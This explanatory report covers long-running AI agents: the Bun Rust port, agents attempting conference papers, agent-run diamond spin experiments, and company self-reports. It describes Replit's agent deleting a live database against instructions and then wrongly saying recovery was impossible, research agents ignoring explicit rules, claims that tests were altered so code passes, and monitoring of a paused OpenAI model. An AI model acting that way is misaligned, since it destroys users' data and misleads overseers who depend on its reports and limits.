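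The reviewers found bugs that the compiler had missed. In one case, the new code set a system library to close a connection a moment later but freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would have used the freed memory, then tried to free it again.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why tests considered good enough to justify accepting a million lines of unreviewed code had missed the bugs that prompted the rewrite. Kelley created Zig and has an interest in its reputation, but he is right that a program can pass every test and still be faulty. However, the port relied on the tests less than he suggests, because they only had to show that the new version behaved like the old one, while Rust's compiler checked for the memory errors they had missed.

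The compiler's protection is also incomplete, because about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can use memory in ways the compiler can't verify. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a long-time user of Bun, takes the number of these blocks as a sign that the rewrite didn't deliver the promised safety. Sumner says 78% of them are a single line, such as a call to one of the older libraries that Bun still uses, and expects their number to fall.

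Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that some critics also said the developers had altered tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted a test, but that doesn't rule out changes to what a test expects. Such changes can be legitimate. For example, one test failed because it expected an error on a deeply nested file that the new version could read. Someone independent would have to check each altered test to settle the matter.

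By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, or things that worked before the port and then broke, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, a line that checks the result of an action always carries out the action. The Rust version would have looked almost identical to a reviewer comparing the two files, but it is left out of the finished program that users download. The action was therefore never carried out, and some web pages no longer updated properly while developers were editing them.

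Another regression came from a placeholder number that an agent had put in and never replaced. It cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently no test stored close to that many names.

The true number of regressions is probably higher than 19, because most users hadn't yet installed the new version. The first stable release came on 20 August (*Bun 1.4*, 2026). Two weeks later, version 1.4.1 fixed another 202 issues, some of which may date from the port (*Bun v1.4.1*, 2026).

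There is also independent evidence that the port fixed real problems. In a test script from Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, the old version used more than 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 repetitions, while the new version stayed at around 118 megabytes through 4,096. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, which confirms that Anthropic was already using the port in a widely used product. However, Kelley points out that the work that made Bun's program file smaller was largely unrelated to Rust, so comparing the two releases exaggerates the effect of changing language.

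### The cost, and the months after the merge

At Anthropic's public prices, the model's work up to the merge cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. If so, the AI cost about $55,000 per engineer-year, well below an engineer's salary in the United States. He adds that without AI the team would never have spent a year on this and would have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time.

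The $165,000 excludes his own time and everything after 14 May. The port was merged 11 days after it started, and a stable release took another 14 weeks. In those weeks the team put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review and set up software that feeds the program random input around the clock to find crashes. The team also added many new features, so the port wasn't responsible for the whole delay.

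Piirainen lists the release dates that the team announced and missed, beginning with 7 July. He also counted more than 5,000 open pull requests. In the previous month, an automated account had made about 20 times as many commits as Sumner. Many of the open pull requests may be duplicates or abandoned, but the backlog looks like the review bottleneck at the software company that doubled its output.

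### Research questions without a test suite

Research often has no equivalent of Bun's tests, because the hard part is deciding what would count as a good answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions of this kind. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent worked on each question for up to six days and had to write a paper good enough for such a conference. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers.

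Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credit, its own machine and web access. Both agents did all the engineering without human help, from writing the code to running the experiments. Reviewers confidently judged both papers to be clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviewers mainly complained that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The agents had started well, with ideas close to those of the original researchers. But they tested these ideas on small hand-built or synthetic datasets, found no effect, and presented this as a substantial finding. A test on so little data may miss an effect that exists. The reviewers also found the papers hard to read and saw little reason to prefer their methods to earlier ones.

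According to the logs, both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterward. They spent less than half of their model budget and stopped with hours left, although their instructions encouraged them to use what remained and the papers didn't meet their own standard for success. They also ignored explicit rules, including the length limit, so a conference would have rejected both papers before reviewing the research.

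The agents had evidence that the papers were weak. Their instructions told them to get reviews from other AI systems, and over dozens of rounds their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the objections that the researchers raised later, but the agents responded by adding caveats to the text. Copies of a model also criticised one another's work in the Bun port, but those criticisms usually identified a fault in a particular line, which another agent could fix and the tests could check. Fixing a dataset that is too small to support the conclusion means giving up days of work and designing a new study, and nothing forced these agents to do that.

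Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach after months on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues also had no human researcher attempt the questions in six days, so a person might have failed to meet the standard too. They repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, and got nearly all the same failures. The failures are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one system, but newer models may do better, and the researchers plan to test some.

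Their method has an advantage over judging AI-written papers by whether a conference accepts them. Such papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and report only those accepted. Conference decisions also depend heavily on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, its organisers found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

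### Research with something to measure

Agents have done better at research in which software can score each attempt. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, from August 2026, also had measurable targets in their work on making AI systems do what people intend. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects with such targets. In one, by Wen and colleagues, agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a strong model using only the guidance of a weaker one. The weaker model stood in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The agents were scored on how well the strong model performed after training, and Wen and colleagues reported that they outperformed a limited human baseline.

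With a score like this, an agent can try a hundred variations and keep the best without having to judge which ideas are promising. People already made the difficult judgement when they decided that a higher score was worth having, and they still have to check that a high-scoring method also works outside the test.

A university laboratory in Yokohama, Japan, gave agents more of that judgement. Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, gave agents the roles of a research group: several to propose questions, a principal investigator to choose among them, one to check the mathematics by computer, one to run experiments, a manager, and reviewers. The experiments used a diamond full of tiny defects that behave like magnets, called spins. Microwave pulses turn the spins, and a laser reads out their average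 state. Each spin responds to a pulse slightly differently, so the average is hard to predict.

The principal investigator, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6, rejected 75 proposals over about 30 hours because they were already known, illogical, unimportant or impossible to test. It eventually accepted a revised proposal to find how many measurements a researcher needs to predict the average response to every sequence of up to *L* pulses that differ only in phase (their timing within the microwave's cycle). The proposal showed that 8*L*² + 6*L* + 1 measurements would be enough. The principal investigator then proved that the exact number is *L*² + 1, so sequences of up to three pulses need 10 measurements instead of 91.

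The proof treats the responses as combinations of basic patterns. For sequences of up to *L* pulses there are exactly *L*² + 1 independent patterns, so measuring that many suitable sequences is enough to calculate the response to any other as a weighted sum. With fewer measurements, two different collections of spins could give the same results on every measured sequence but differ on an unmeasured one.

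The agents then tested this on the diamond. The principal investigator turned down the first design because ordinary interpolation, which estimates a missing value from its neighbours, would have predicted the same results. The first long run with a new design met all ten accuracy criteria the agents had set beforehand, but it failed two control checks. The signal had drifted during the morning and jumped at 11:48, when someone switched on the lights. The principal investigator classed the run as inconclusive, and the agents changed how they collected the data without relaxing the criteria. A second run, lasting six hours, passed every check. It measured the quantity that separated the theories as 40.0 ± 0.4. The agents' formula predicted 39.7 ± 1.3, and interpolation predicted zero.

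People still did a good deal of the work:

- They conceived the study, designed the system of agents and connected it to the equipment.
- They built the apparatus and described to the agents what it could do.
- They set limits on voltage and power, which a separate safety agent applied before each experiment.
- They reviewed the manuscript and took responsibility for its claims.

The statement of contributions also credits Mansouri with analysing the data and drafting the manuscript, but according to another statement, agents helped with both. This leaves some doubt about how much of the final reasoning and writing the agents did alone.

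Mansouri and colleagues' agents handled criticism better than those in the NeurIPS test, perhaps because the principal investigator could stop the work. Kotalwar and colleagues' experiment with simulated teams also suggested that binding checks are useful. However, the two studies set different standards. An experiment can confirm a prediction, but it can't show that the result is new or important. The only independent reviewers the paper describes were AI agents. The agents' instructions also excluded ideas from earlier projects, so this investigation may be the best of several.

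### What the AI companies report about their own agents

OpenAI and Anthropic have data on many more long tasks than these case reports cover. OpenAI found that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that its agents completed successfully. If this finding covers the same tasks as its October estimate that agents finish 35% alone, more than 70% would have succeeded, and human help would have at least doubled the number of successes. However, the two figures may cover different months and kinds of task. An intervention could also be anything from a one-line answer to an hour of repairs, which greatly affects how much time the agent saves.

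Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervise the work in that category, so Claude did not do a quarter of the research alone. Anthropic's own models assigned the ratings. The index measures who directs the work rather than how good it is, so a poor project led by Claude would still raise the share.

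Both companies sell agents and are reporting on themselves, but OpenAI's figure is somewhat more believable because a company trying to make its agents look independent would not choose it. Outsiders could test either claim by reading a random sample of the logs and rating the results without knowing how much a person had helped.

### A deleted database and a paused model

In July 2025, the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records of more than a thousand companies and executives. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

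The agent had been clearly instructed to change nothing, but it still had the technical ability to delete the data. Replit responded by separating the development database from the live one, so that an agent making the same mistake would affect only a copy. The agents in the Bun port had a similar accident when they erased one another's unfinished work. This delayed Sumner only briefly, because the agents were not working on the version that customers used and could redo what they had lost.

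OpenAI's case, from July 2026, concerns a model that worked for long periods inside the company. OpenAI paused the model and later brought it back with monitoring. Monitoring matters most on long runs, because a series of actions can be harmful even when each looks acceptable by itself, and nobody reads the log of an overnight run. Monitoring software can follow the whole run but may react too late to prevent an irreversible action, so it doesn't replace limits on what the agent can do. Bringing the model back also doesn't show how reliable the monitoring is, since a period without incidents could mean that the monitoring works or that nothing dangerous came up.

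### Conditions that separate the cases

The cases differ in whether the agents had a verifier, whether they had limited permissions, whether people could undo mistakes, and whether the goal was clear.

| Case | Verifier | Limits on the agents | Undoing mistakes | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | Compiler and tests | Instructions, plus enforced limits on memory and processor time | Easy before the merge | Behave like the old version |
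| Two research questions | None for quality; AI reviews that the agents could sidestep | Fixed time and budget | Easy, since the result was a draft | A publishable answer |
| Diamond experiments | Mathematical checks, criteria and controls fixed beforehand | Preset voltage and power | Mostly easy, by repeating a run | Open at first, then a numerical prediction |
| Replit's agent | None that stopped the deletion | Could delete live data | Only by restoring the data | Make no changes |

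A verifier and a clear goal help an agent produce good work, while limited permissions and reversibility reduce the harm when it doesn't. The two rejected papers wasted computing time but hurt nobody, because writing a bad draft changes nothing outside the agent's own machine. Replit's agent had a clear instruction, but that didn't protect the data. Someone planning an overnight run therefore has to ask separately whether the agent will notice its mistakes and what it could damage if it doesn't.

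A verifier also has to cover the behavior that matters. Gergely lists an extremely robust test suite as one of three requirements for repeating the Bun port, and even Bun's suite missed 19 regressions. Most companies' tests cover much less. A company that wants to port an old billing system might first have to write tests for it, which takes people who know how the system behaves and could cost more than the port.

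Gergely's other two requirements are a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how good the result will be, and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. The Bun port is hard to compare with the NeurIPS test because Sumner had worked on Bun for five years and corrected the process whenever it went wrong, while the agents in the NeurIPS test had nobody to correct them. The models and budgets also differed. The port may have succeeded because of its tests, because of Sumner, or only because it had both.

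Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the NeurIPS test with one change. Ten hours into the run, by which point both agents in the original test had dropped their most ambitious aims, an expert would spend an hour reading the plan and telling the agent what to change. If the papers then came close to acceptance, the agents had mainly lacked expert advice at the right moment. If the papers were still clear rejections, an hour of advice could not replace a verifier, and an expert would have to stay involved throughout.
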